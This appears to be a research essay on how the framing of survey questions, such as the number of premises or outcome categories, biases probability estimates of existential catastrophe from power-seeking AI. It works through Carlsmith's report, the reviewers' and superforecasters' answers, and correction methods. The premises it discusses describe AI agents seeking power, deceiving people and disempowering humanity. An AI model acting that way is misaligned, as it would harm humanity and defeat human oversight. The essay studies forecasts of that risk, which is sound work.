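His answers lie on both sides of 1/2, so a pull toward 1/2 would hardly have changed their product. If λ were 0.6, the beliefs behind them would multiply to 5.6 percent, and someone with those beliefs would answer a direct question with about 15 percent. The product of the answers would be a third of the direct estimate, as we would expect from the formula, but much closer to the 5.6 percent the person actually believes.

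### The same argument with three premises

Carlsmith knew that the number of premises might affect the total, since people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises. He gave 65 percent for powerful agents being possible, 35 percent for safe ones being much harder to build, and 20 percent for unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6 percent, which is close to his original total.

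If the shorter version had only merged some of the original premises, the formula with a λ of 0.6 would have predicted about 8.4 percent. The comparison is only weak evidence against a pull toward 1/2, because Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent. He was also used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he doubted that the appendix did much to remove any bias. A better test would give the three premises to people who had never seen the six.

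The appendix also includes a reversed form of both versions, which uses the probability that things go well at each step. Each answer in the six-premise version is 100 percent minus the original, so 65 percent becomes 35 and 80 becomes 20. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 95 percent, which is equivalent to the original estimate.

Carlsmith wanted to counter the feeling that doubting a claim is more respectable than accepting it, whatever the claim is. Reversing the wording could help with that, but it can't reveal a pull toward 1/2. Under the formula, anyone who gives a statement 65 percent will give its opposite 35 percent, so the total stays the same.

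### The reviewers' answers

Carlsmith's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, invited people to review the report and give their own probabilities. In its instructions (Aschenbrenner 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*), it asked only for "a loose sense" of what reviewers thought about imprecisely defined claims. Twelve sets of answers are public, with overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002 percent to over 77 percent and a median just under 3 percent.

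The reviewers' highest total is more than a million times the lowest, so the structure of the argument clearly didn't force them toward one conclusion. If most of them had answered close to 1/2 for every premise, the totals would have clustered near 1/64, or 1.6 percent.

The separate answers don't cluster around 50 percent either. Eleven reviewers answered using the six premises, giving 64 probabilities in total. Eight of these were exactly 50 percent, and 11 were between 40 and 60 percent. Twenty were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. But this count wouldn't reveal a weaker pull toward 50 percent, because a reviewer who believed 91 percent and answered 80 would still be well outside the 40 to 60 percent range.

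Carlsmith's own numbers may have influenced the reviewers more than the number 1/2 did. They had read his report before answering, and four of the eleven gave the same 80 percent as Carlsmith for strong incentives. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises. He may have agreed with all three, but people who had not seen Carlsmith's numbers would have provided a more independent check.

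Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5 percent, a tenth of Carlsmith's, because he disagreed about the other three premises. He gave 25 percent for powerful agents being possible by 2070, 20 percent for humanity losing power, and 50 percent for that being a catastrophe. A direct question would have shown the tenfold difference but not which premises caused it.

His main argument was that competition would keep unsafe AI in check, just as it restrains companies and countries. He thought humanity would lose power only if one system became far more capable very suddenly, or if many systems failed in the same way and deceived people for years. Carlsmith replied that many systems could easily share a fault, because if nobody has learned how to make powerful agents safe, everyone who builds one will build an unsafe one.

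Their dispute is partly about how much assuming the third premise should change the probability of the fifth. Someone who assumes that safe agents are much harder to build should also expect many unsafe ones, which makes it less likely that safe systems will hold them back. A reviewer who doesn't account for this will give the fifth premise too low a probability, even without any bias toward 1/2.

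### Did six premises make the risk look smaller?

Nate Soares, who gave the highest total, thought Carlsmith's method made the risk look much too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who want to appear reasonably uncertain will give each premise a moderate probability. Six such answers push the total toward 1/64 (about 1.6 percent), and three push it toward 1/8 (12.5 percent). Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided the argument.

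Soares also compared the two versions using his own numbers. He gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He gave the six premises 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. The longer version splits the second premise into two (100 and 90 percent) and the third into three (95, 95 and 100 percent), and his combined probability for each fell from 95 to about 90 percent.

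Soares's total was lower with the longer chain, as partition dependence predicts, and the same person answered both versions. But he was choosing numbers quickly to illustrate a bias he already believed in, and he had guessed beforehand that the longer chain would give a lower total. The drop is also small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. The number of premises can't explain much of that gap, because the estimates were still 77 percent and 5 percent on the three-premise version.

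Soares didn't think Carlsmith's reversed versions solved the problem. They still allow humanity to survive if any one thing goes right, so moderate answers to six premises push the chance of survival toward 63/64. He suggested also writing a set of premises for survival that must all hold. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If someone gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival would be 22.5 percent.

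Carlsmith found this useful, but replied that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three were missing. If its chance of surviving in that case were 20 percent, for example, its overall chance would be 38 percent instead of 22.5. He thought some arguments do depend on many things being true at once, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It makes sense to split that prediction into steps because each one is a separate reason for doubt. He thought the AI argument needed at least two separate claims, and probably three: powerful AI arrives, it is hard to make safe, and people fail to make it safe.

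Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, thought the argument led people to focus on the wrong question, whether a particular AI system or group of systems will take power. Lifland thought they should also ask how humanity could reach a lasting state in which nobody deploys such a system. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent, but a person who pictures a single developer may give a number closer to 5 percent.

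Lifland added that high probabilities may be right for some premises even though they feel overconfident. His own probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30 percent, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent. Carlsmith agreed that a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems was important and that the report could have stressed it more. But he thought asking how humanity could reach a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing safe AI.

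The formula suggests that a pull toward 1/2 would affect these reviewers very differently. The table assumes a λ of 0.6 and includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also expects powerful AI to be very dangerous.

| Reviewer | Product of stated answers | Product of implied beliefs | Predicted answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Lifland | 30% | 55% | 53% |
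| Kokotajlo | 44% | 72% | 64% |

If the formula is right, the chain would make Lifland and Kokotajlo seem much less worried than they are, but would barely change Carlsmith's total. Soares's objection would therefore apply mainly to people who, like him, give high probabilities to nearly all the premises.

Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise and another for the overall risk. For eight of them, the overall figure is within a percentage point of the product of their premise probabilities, so they probably just multiplied. The ninth, Kokotajlo, gave an overall figure of 65 percent, which is 21 points above his product and almost exactly what the formula predicts for a direct question. His answer is a small piece of evidence for the formula.

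One match is weak evidence, especially since the λ of 0.6 is only an illustration. Kokotajlo had raised the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have deliberately corrected for it. His overall figure may also include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises.

### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked through the premises on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments. Everyone could update their answers in May 2023.

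| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful agents are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
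| *Product of the six numbers* | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Median answer for the whole argument* | – | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises and much less confident in the other three. Their medians imply about a 10 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but only a 0.5 percent chance that humanity loses power. Carlsmith regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to skilled forecasters.

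Their final median for the whole argument was five times the product of their medians for the premises. This comparison isn't valid, because the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products, so the gap isn't good evidence of partition dependence even though it resembles what partition dependence predicts.

Multiplying the median answers for each premise can give a different result from the median overall probability, even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives 90 and 10 percent, the second gives 10 and 90, and the third gives 10 and 10. Their overall probabilities are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median is 9 percent. But the median for each premise is 10 percent, and those medians multiply to only 1 percent. If the third person had given 90 percent for both premises, the medians would multiply to 81 percent, while the median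 overall probability would still be 9 percent.

The first round shows that this problem arises in practice. In September 2022, the product of the medians was 0.9 percent and the median total was 0.3 percent, the reverse of the order eight months later. Partition dependence is unlikely to have reversed in that time, so differences of this kind are weak evidence about it.

### Comparing each forecaster's total with the product

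The superforecasters' survey explained that people might not fully take account of the earlier premises, or might avoid extreme probabilities. It then asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different result from estimating the probability of all six premises directly, and in which direction. This was a better comparison than any between separate surveys, because both numbers would describe the same event by the same date.

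The public spreadsheet of forecasts has no column for the replies, but it includes most forecasters' totals from the first round. Of the 21 forecasters, 17 gave a definite total and a full set of premise answers, so the two can be compared. The other four left a question blank, gave only an upper limit or two alternatives for the total, or used two definitions that the spreadsheet averages together.

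Thirteen of the 17 totals match the product, apart from rounding or very small differences. The other four are below.

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave a probability for the whole argument that was higher than the product of their premise probabilities, as we would expect if answers are pulled toward 1/2. But the two largest differences may come from respondents misunderstanding the fifth premise, that humanity loses power, and giving an overall probability instead of assuming that the first four premises were true. AI expert 4 gave 5 percent for both this premise and the whole argument, and AI expert 9 gave 15 percent for both. Of the other two respondents, one gave a total somewhat above the product and the other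 gave one somewhat below.

The 13 matches don't show that direct estimates would have agreed with the chain. Someone who works out the product and writes it in the last box hasn't made a second estimate. Even those who tried to estimate the total separately had just spent a long time on the six premises, so their second number would probably have stayed close to the first. Testing for agreement would require asking some people for a direct estimate before they saw any premises.

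The superforecasters' separate answers don't suggest that they avoided extreme numbers. Of 125 first-round answers, 56 were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, and 25 were between 40 and 60 percent.

A pull toward 1/2 would also have made the superforecasters' final result too high. With a λ of 0.6, the beliefs behind their May 2023 medians would multiply to about 0.02 percent, a tenth of the figure in the table. Someone with those beliefs would answer about 0.6 percent to a direct question. So if the chain made the superforecasters underestimate the risk, it was probably for another reason, such as failing to take full account of the earlier premises or leaving out other routes to a catastrophe.

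### Direct questions to superforecasters

Good Judgment also asked a question that didn't use the six premises. It told forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 and asked for the probability that, by 2200, losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's future potential. The median was 6 percent.

This appears far higher than the chain's result. The six premises include the arrival of powerful agents, which the superforecasters thought 80 percent likely. Assuming that such agents arrive raises the product of the medians only from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent, and the median for the whole argument only from 1 to about 1.3 percent.

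But the AGI question allows an extra 130 years for a catastrophe to happen. It also starts from a stronger assumption, since the superforecasters gave AGI only a 40 percent chance of existing by 2070, half the figure for Carlsmith's powerful agents. They must have thought AGI was harder to achieve, and a world with it could well be more dangerous. Multiplying the 40 and 6 percent medians gives roughly 2.4 percent for AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe by 2200, which isn't obviously inconsistent with 1 percent for Carlsmith's scenario by 2070.

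Other forecasts by superforecasters suggest that low estimates of AI risk don't depend on splitting the risk into premises. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Despite incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much. Participants directly estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100, while the specialists gave 1.1 and 3 percent.

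The superforecasters' direct answers are about as low as the result of the six-premise chain. Extinction is a narrower outcome than losing power, so direct answers about it should be somewhat lower, and the two groups of superforecasters may have differed. Still, if the six premises were the main reason for the 0.2 percent figure, a direct question should have produced a much higher figure. The gap between specialists and superforecasters also appears when the question has no premises.

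The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Their accuracy so far therefore doesn't show which group to believe.

### How the first premises have changed

All the answers to Carlsmith's premises date from 2021 to 2023. AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete fiercely to improve them, so the first two premises look considerably more likely than they did in 2021. It is still debatable whether any current system meets all of Carlsmith's conditions.

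Updating these two premises can't change the totals much. Treating both as certain would raise the total from Carlsmith's original answers from 5.1 to 9.9 percent, and the total from the superforecasters' final medians from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Nearly all the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from the later premises, on whether unsafe agents would do enormous damage and whether people could stop them. Experience with current agents may have changed people's minds about those premises too, but nobody can work out the new answers from the old ones.

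More recent work still splits AI risk into steps, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts for the probability of each step of an AI catastrophe and compared the product with direct estimates from a separate group.

No one randomly assigned Carlsmith's reviewers or the superforecasters to chains of different lengths. Carlsmith and Soares answered both the three-premise and six-premise versions, but each already knew about the suspected bias, and Carlsmith was trying to make his totals agree. A randomized experiment would be simple to run with the premises Carlsmith has already written. One group could answer the six-premise version, a second could answer the three-premise version, and a third could give only a direct estimate of the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date.

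## How can a questionnaire be designed to limit or correct the effect?

Anyone who writes a questionnaire has to choose a partition, but they can reduce its effect on the answers, or measure the effect and adjust for it. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) call the tendency to give similar probabilities to all events *equalizing bias*. They class it as difficult to correct, like other biases that tend to resist logic, training and tools. A warning at the top of the form is therefore unlikely to be enough, especially since Fox and Clemen found the bias even among leading decision analysts.

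### Settling the categories first

The writer can show respondents a draft list, ask which outcomes they would separate, merge or add, and request probabilities only once everyone has agreed on the list. This helps with vague categories and forgotten outcomes, and makes it harder for the writer to choose a list that produces a preferred result. But an agreed list of five outcomes still has an ignorance prior of 1/5 for each. It is unclear whether anyone has tested if people rely less on a list they helped to write.

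*Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* points out that a common partition could make experts' probabilities less informative, because experts often think about the same problem in quite different ways. A computer scientist might divide the future of AI by which safety methods work, and an economist by what happens to wages. If both have to use "good", "neutral" and "bad", neither can answer in the terms they know best.

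Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend that, once the list is fixed, people rank the events and then judge ratios instead of dividing up 100 points. Someone might rank catastrophe as the least likely of five outcomes and say that the others are four, six, five and four times as likely. The five weights add up to 20, so catastrophe gets 1/20, or 5 percent. This could help because nobody sees a total to share out. But if people also shrink the ratios toward 1, the effect returns. With a λ of 0.6, "four times as likely" would become 2.3 times, and catastrophe would end up at 9 percent, about the same as with the ordinary list.

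They also suggest using a hierarchy of questions, for example by asking first how likely the outcome is to be bad and then how likely a bad outcome is to be a catastrophe. For someone who believes that these probabilities are 25 and 20 percent, the log-odds formula gives answers of 34 and 30 percent, which multiply to 10 percent. That is closer to the person's actual belief of 5 percent than the 14.6 percent from a single yes-or-no question, but still twice as high. They also recommend avoiding splits in which one side is much more likely than the other, which is hard to do when asking about a rare catastrophe.

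### Using several lists

If no single list is right, it seems natural to use several and average the answers. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, collected data that show how well this might work. They asked people how often ten flips of a fair coin would produce exactly five heads (the correct answer is 24.6 percent) and paid them more for accurate answers. Each person answered with four different lists, ranging from one with a line for every possible number of heads to one with only "five heads" and "anything else".

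| Entries on the list | Ignorance prior for five heads | Mean answer, first experiment | Mean answer, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 32% |
| 3 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 39% | 34% |

The answers rise with the ignorance prior in both experiments, although people knew they were answering repeatedly about the same coin flips. Benjamin and colleagues say the effect was stronger than they had expected. Seeing several lists evidently didn't prompt people to make their answers consistent.

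Several lists are more useful for measuring the effect than for canceling it. Averaging the four lists gives 31 percent in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second, both too high, and the 11-entry list alone came closer each time. An average depends less on one writer's choice of list, but it is still biased if most of the lists shift answers in the same direction, as they usually do for a rare event. In the earlier illustration, a belief of 5 percent became 14.6 percent in a yes-or-no question and 8.9 percent on a list of five, which average about 12 percent.

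### Letting respondents choose the cut points

For a quantity such as a date, the writer can avoid ranges by asking for *quantiles*, the values that the quantity has a given chance of not exceeding. In the earlier bridge example, one reasonable set of periods gave an opening before 2040 an ignorance prior of 3/4, and another gave it 1/4. The writer could instead ask for the years by which the bridge has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being open, so that respondents divide the future into periods themselves.

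A related method asks people to split the possibilities into two events that they would be equally willing to bet on. If the two probabilities add up to 1, each event has a probability of 1/2. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* tested this method and found that people's answers didn't depend on a preference for betting on events whose workings they understood. But the experiment also showed how the probabilities might fail to add up to 1, in which case the two equally likely events wouldn't each have a probability of 1/2. The experiment didn't compare the method with a list of fixed ranges, so it can't show how much partition dependence the method removes.

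Asking for quantiles may worsen another bias, overconfidence, which tends to make people give ranges that are too narrow. To counter it, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend fixing the values and asking for probabilities instead. A survey writer may therefore have to choose which bias to risk. AI Impacts avoids this choice by giving each form of the question to half of its respondents.

Quantiles don't suit an event that may never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will ever cause human extinction can't name the year by which the probability reaches 10 percent.

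If a survey needs fixed ranges, the writer can at least make them about equally likely. Benjamin and colleagues did this for 1,000 coin flips, using five ranges whose true probabilities were all between 18 and 21.5 percent. People gave the two outermost ranges 26 and 27 percent. A pull toward equal shares of 20 percent can't explain such high answers, so people must have overestimated the chance of extreme results. Nobody knows the true probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI, but a writer could choose periods that forecasters in an earlier survey thought equally likely. New respondents who leaned toward an even split would then lean toward the earlier forecasts. That is better than leaning toward an arbitrary number, but it could make old opinions last longer than they should.

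### Direct estimates, premise chains and what to publish

When a risk depends on several premises, each respondent can give both a direct estimate of the risk and a probability for each premise, with a random half giving the direct estimate first. The two kinds of question should be on separate pages, and the questionnaire shouldn't show the product of the premise probabilities until the end. Most of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a total that matched their product, so a direct estimate given after the premises isn't independent of them. The cleanest comparison uses only each person's first set of answers.

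This makes the survey longer, and some people will give up or hurry. If the two numbers disagree, the comparison also doesn't show which is better. But respondents who are asked to explain the gap may notice that they left out a route to catastrophe or didn't take full account of the earlier premises, and they can then correct that.

The easiest measure is to publish the ignorance prior beside each result. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the entry for "extremely bad" would then show a mean of 9 percent and an ignorance prior of 20 percent, so readers could see that any bias from the list toward that prior would have raised the answer. For a chain of six yes-or-no premises, the ignorance prior would be 1/64, or 1.6 percent. Publishing it doesn't make the answers more accurate, and it could mislead readers if respondents had a different partition in mind. It should also be left off the questionnaire,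 because respondents might copy it.

### Correcting with interior additivity

In a chapter of *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Kugler, Smith and colleagues, 2008), Clemen argues that decision analysts should turn psychological models into precise methods for correcting biases, as well as warning people about them. He complains that much of the practice at the time still relied on techniques from the 1970s and early 1980s.

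Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, developed one such method. In their model, an answer is a weighted average of the support a person sees for an event and an equal share for every category. For a yes-or-no question, this means

answer = λ × belief + (1 − λ) × 1/2.

Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that there are other possibilities besides them. The answer for "A or B" and the answer for B alone both contain the same (1 − λ) × 1/2, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

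answer for (A or B) − answer for B = λ × belief in A.

The difference is the same whichever event B is, a property called *interior additivity*. This doesn't hold for an event that is certain, because people give that event a probability of 100 percent, without bias toward 1/2.

An invented example shows how the property can yield an adjusted distribution. Someone with a λ of 0.6 believes that tomorrow's high has a 20 percent chance of being below 10 degrees, a 50 percent chance of being from 10 to 20, and a 30 percent chance of being above 20. When asked three yes-or-no questions, this person gives probabilities of 32 percent for below 10, 50 percent for 10 to 20, and 62 percent for 20 or below.

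| Range | Subtraction | Difference | Difference divided by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 62 − 50 | 12 | 20% |
| 10 to 20 | 62 − 32 | 30 | 50% |
| Above 20 | 68 − 50 | 18 | 30% |

The 68 in the last row is the probability of at least 10 degrees, or 100 minus 32. The differences add up to 60 because λ is 0.6. Dividing each difference by this total recovers the original beliefs, so the researcher doesn't need to know λ in advance.

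Clemen and Ulu report experimental evidence for the model, but call their evidence for the correction preliminary. The correction doesn't depend heavily on the exact formula. If a person's beliefs were 5, 50 and 45 percent and their answers followed the log-odds formula instead, the same subtractions would give 4, 50 and 46 percent.

The main difficulty with rare events is that people round their answers. If someone thought a catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening, that belief would appear only as a difference of 0.6 percentage points between two much larger answers, and rounding those answers to multiples of five would hide it.

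### Answers that carry over

Interior additivity needs several related answers from the same person, and earlier answers can affect later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen, Hobbs and Kenney study this problem in online and workbook surveys, where no interviewer is present to notice it. They model each answer as a weighted average of the expert's own probability, the partition, and two anchors from the expert's earlier answers.

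Suppose an expert's belief is 5 percent, the ignorance prior is 20 percent, and the two earlier answers were 30 and 10 percent. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the expert will answer

0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 percent.

An analyst who knew the weights could recover the 5 percent by subtracting the last three terms, which total 8 points, and dividing the remaining 3 points by 0.6. Ignoring the earlier answers would lead the analyst to attribute the whole distortion to the list.

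Prava and colleagues used two data sets to estimate the size of each bias. The order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page could both change the amount of bias, and some anchoring remained even with careful design. They therefore recommend using the model to correct the bias that the design doesn't prevent. This requires enough related answers to estimate the weights, and the correction will be wrong if the weights vary between people or questions in ways the model leaves out.

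### Working back from two lists

Giving each person only one list avoids carry-over between lists. Suppose a random half of a sample answers a yes-or-no question about a catastrophe and the other half sees the catastrophe on a list of five outcomes. Their typical answers are 14.6 and 8.9 percent, which are −1.77 and −2.32 in log odds. The ignorance priors are 1/2 and 1/5, with log odds of 0 and −1.39. If L is the log odds of the belief, the formula gives two equations:

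−1.77 = λ × L

−2.32 = λ × L + (1 − λ) × (−1.39).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves −0.55 = (1 − λ) × (−1.39), so 1 − λ is 0.40 and λ is 0.60. Dividing −1.77 by 0.60 gives an L of −2.95, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent.

The calculation assumes that both halves have the same belief and the same λ, that the analyst knows the ignorance prior each half used, and that the log-odds formula is right. Random assignment should make the two halves' beliefs similar before they see the questions, but λ could still differ, because a longer list might make people think harder. If λ were 0.6 for the yes-or-no question and 0.7 for the list, the second half would answer 7.7 percent. The equations would then give a λ of 0.49 and a belief of 2.6 percent, about half the true figure.

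A mistake about the ignorance prior can hide the bias completely. If everyone given the yes-or-no question thought of the same five outcomes, both halves would answer 8.9 percent. The analyst would conclude that λ was 1 and that people really believed 8.9 percent. This could easily happen, because many people in Ding and Feldman's replication answered near 1/7 without seeing the seven-way wording.

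In this example, the choice of formula affects the estimate less than small errors in the answers do. If people average probabilities instead of log odds, the same two answers imply a λ of 0.81 and a belief of 6.3 percent. If the halves' averages had each changed by one point, to 13.6 and 9.9 percent, the estimated belief would be 7.6 percent. With 15.6 and 7.9 percent, it would be 2.2 percent. Researchers who correct survey results this way should also publish the uncorrected answers and a range for the correction.

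### Combining experts who divide the future differently

Sometimes the experts have already answered, each using a different list of categories. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* presents a way to update a client's beliefs from such answers without forcing the answers into one partition. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* develops a method for a related problem, in which some experts' probabilities don't add up and others answer only some of the questions. Ordinary averaging needs complete and consistent answers from everyone.

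These methods could combine, for example, one researcher's five outcomes for humanity with another's probabilities for a chain of premises. But making a set of answers consistent doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share. If every expert's probability of catastrophe is too high because they all leaned toward 1/2, the combined probability will probably be too high as well.

### A split-sample design for AI risk

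A single survey could test the effects of both the grouping of outcomes and the number of premises by randomly assigning people to five groups. Everyone would first read the same definition of one event, such as that by 2070 AI agents in use outside the laboratory have irreversibly taken power from nearly all of humanity. Each group would then answer in a different form.

- **Yes or no:** the probability that the event happens.
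- **Five outcomes:** the event, and four outcomes in which it doesn't happen and the world economy in 2070 is smaller than today, up to twice as large, two to four times as large, or larger still.
- **Event split by date:** the event before 2050, the event from 2050 to 2070, and the same economic outcomes with the top two merged. This list also has five entries.
- **Six premises:** it becomes possible to build such agents, someone builds them, people use them outside the laboratory, some of them seek power in unintended ways, they take power from nearly all of humanity, and people can't reverse this.
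- **Three premises:** the same six, merged in pairs.

The economic ranges have exact boundaries and don't remind anyone of new disasters. The table shows what someone who believes the probability is 5 percent would answer if λ were 0.6 and the premises were equally likely. If λ were 1, every figure in the last column would be 5 percent.

| Form | Ignorance prior for the event | Predicted result |
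|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1/2 | 14.6% |
| Event split by date | 2/5 | 12.7% |
| Five outcomes | 1/5 | 8.9% |
| Three premises | 1/8 | 7.4% |
| Six premises | 1/64 | 3.2% |

After their first answer, people in the yes-or-no group would go through the six premises on a new page, and people in the six-premise group would give a direct estimate. The analyst would use these second answers to measure carry-over and leave them out of the main comparison. For the chains, the analyst should multiply each person's answers before averaging across people, because a product of medians can be misleading. The analyst should compare averages as well as medians, because medians often stay at round numbers.

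If the answers have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is a guess, 250 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting all of the main differences. The total of 1,250 is less than half the number of researchers who answered the list question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

Partition dependence would show most clearly if the average probability given to the event were highest for the yes-or-no question, lower for the list that splits the event by date, and lowest for the five outcomes. The middle result is weaker evidence than the other two, because naming two periods might itself make the event seem likelier. The chain of three premises should also give a lower probability than the yes-or-no question, and the chain of six should give a lower one still. If the chains differed but the lists didn't, the likelier explanation would be that people hadn't fully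 accounted for the earlier premises. If the lists differed but the chains didn't, people might know enough about the separate steps to rely on their own beliefs.

With 250 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 2.6 points. If the yes-or-no question and the five outcomes gave the same average, the survey would rule out the predicted gap of 5.7 points, and any λ below about 0.75 for beliefs near 5 percent. If the yes-or-no question and the six premises gave the same average, it would rule out a λ below about 0.88. These limits hold only if people use the partitions they are given, so the survey should also ask a random subset of respondents which possibilities they had in mind when they answered.
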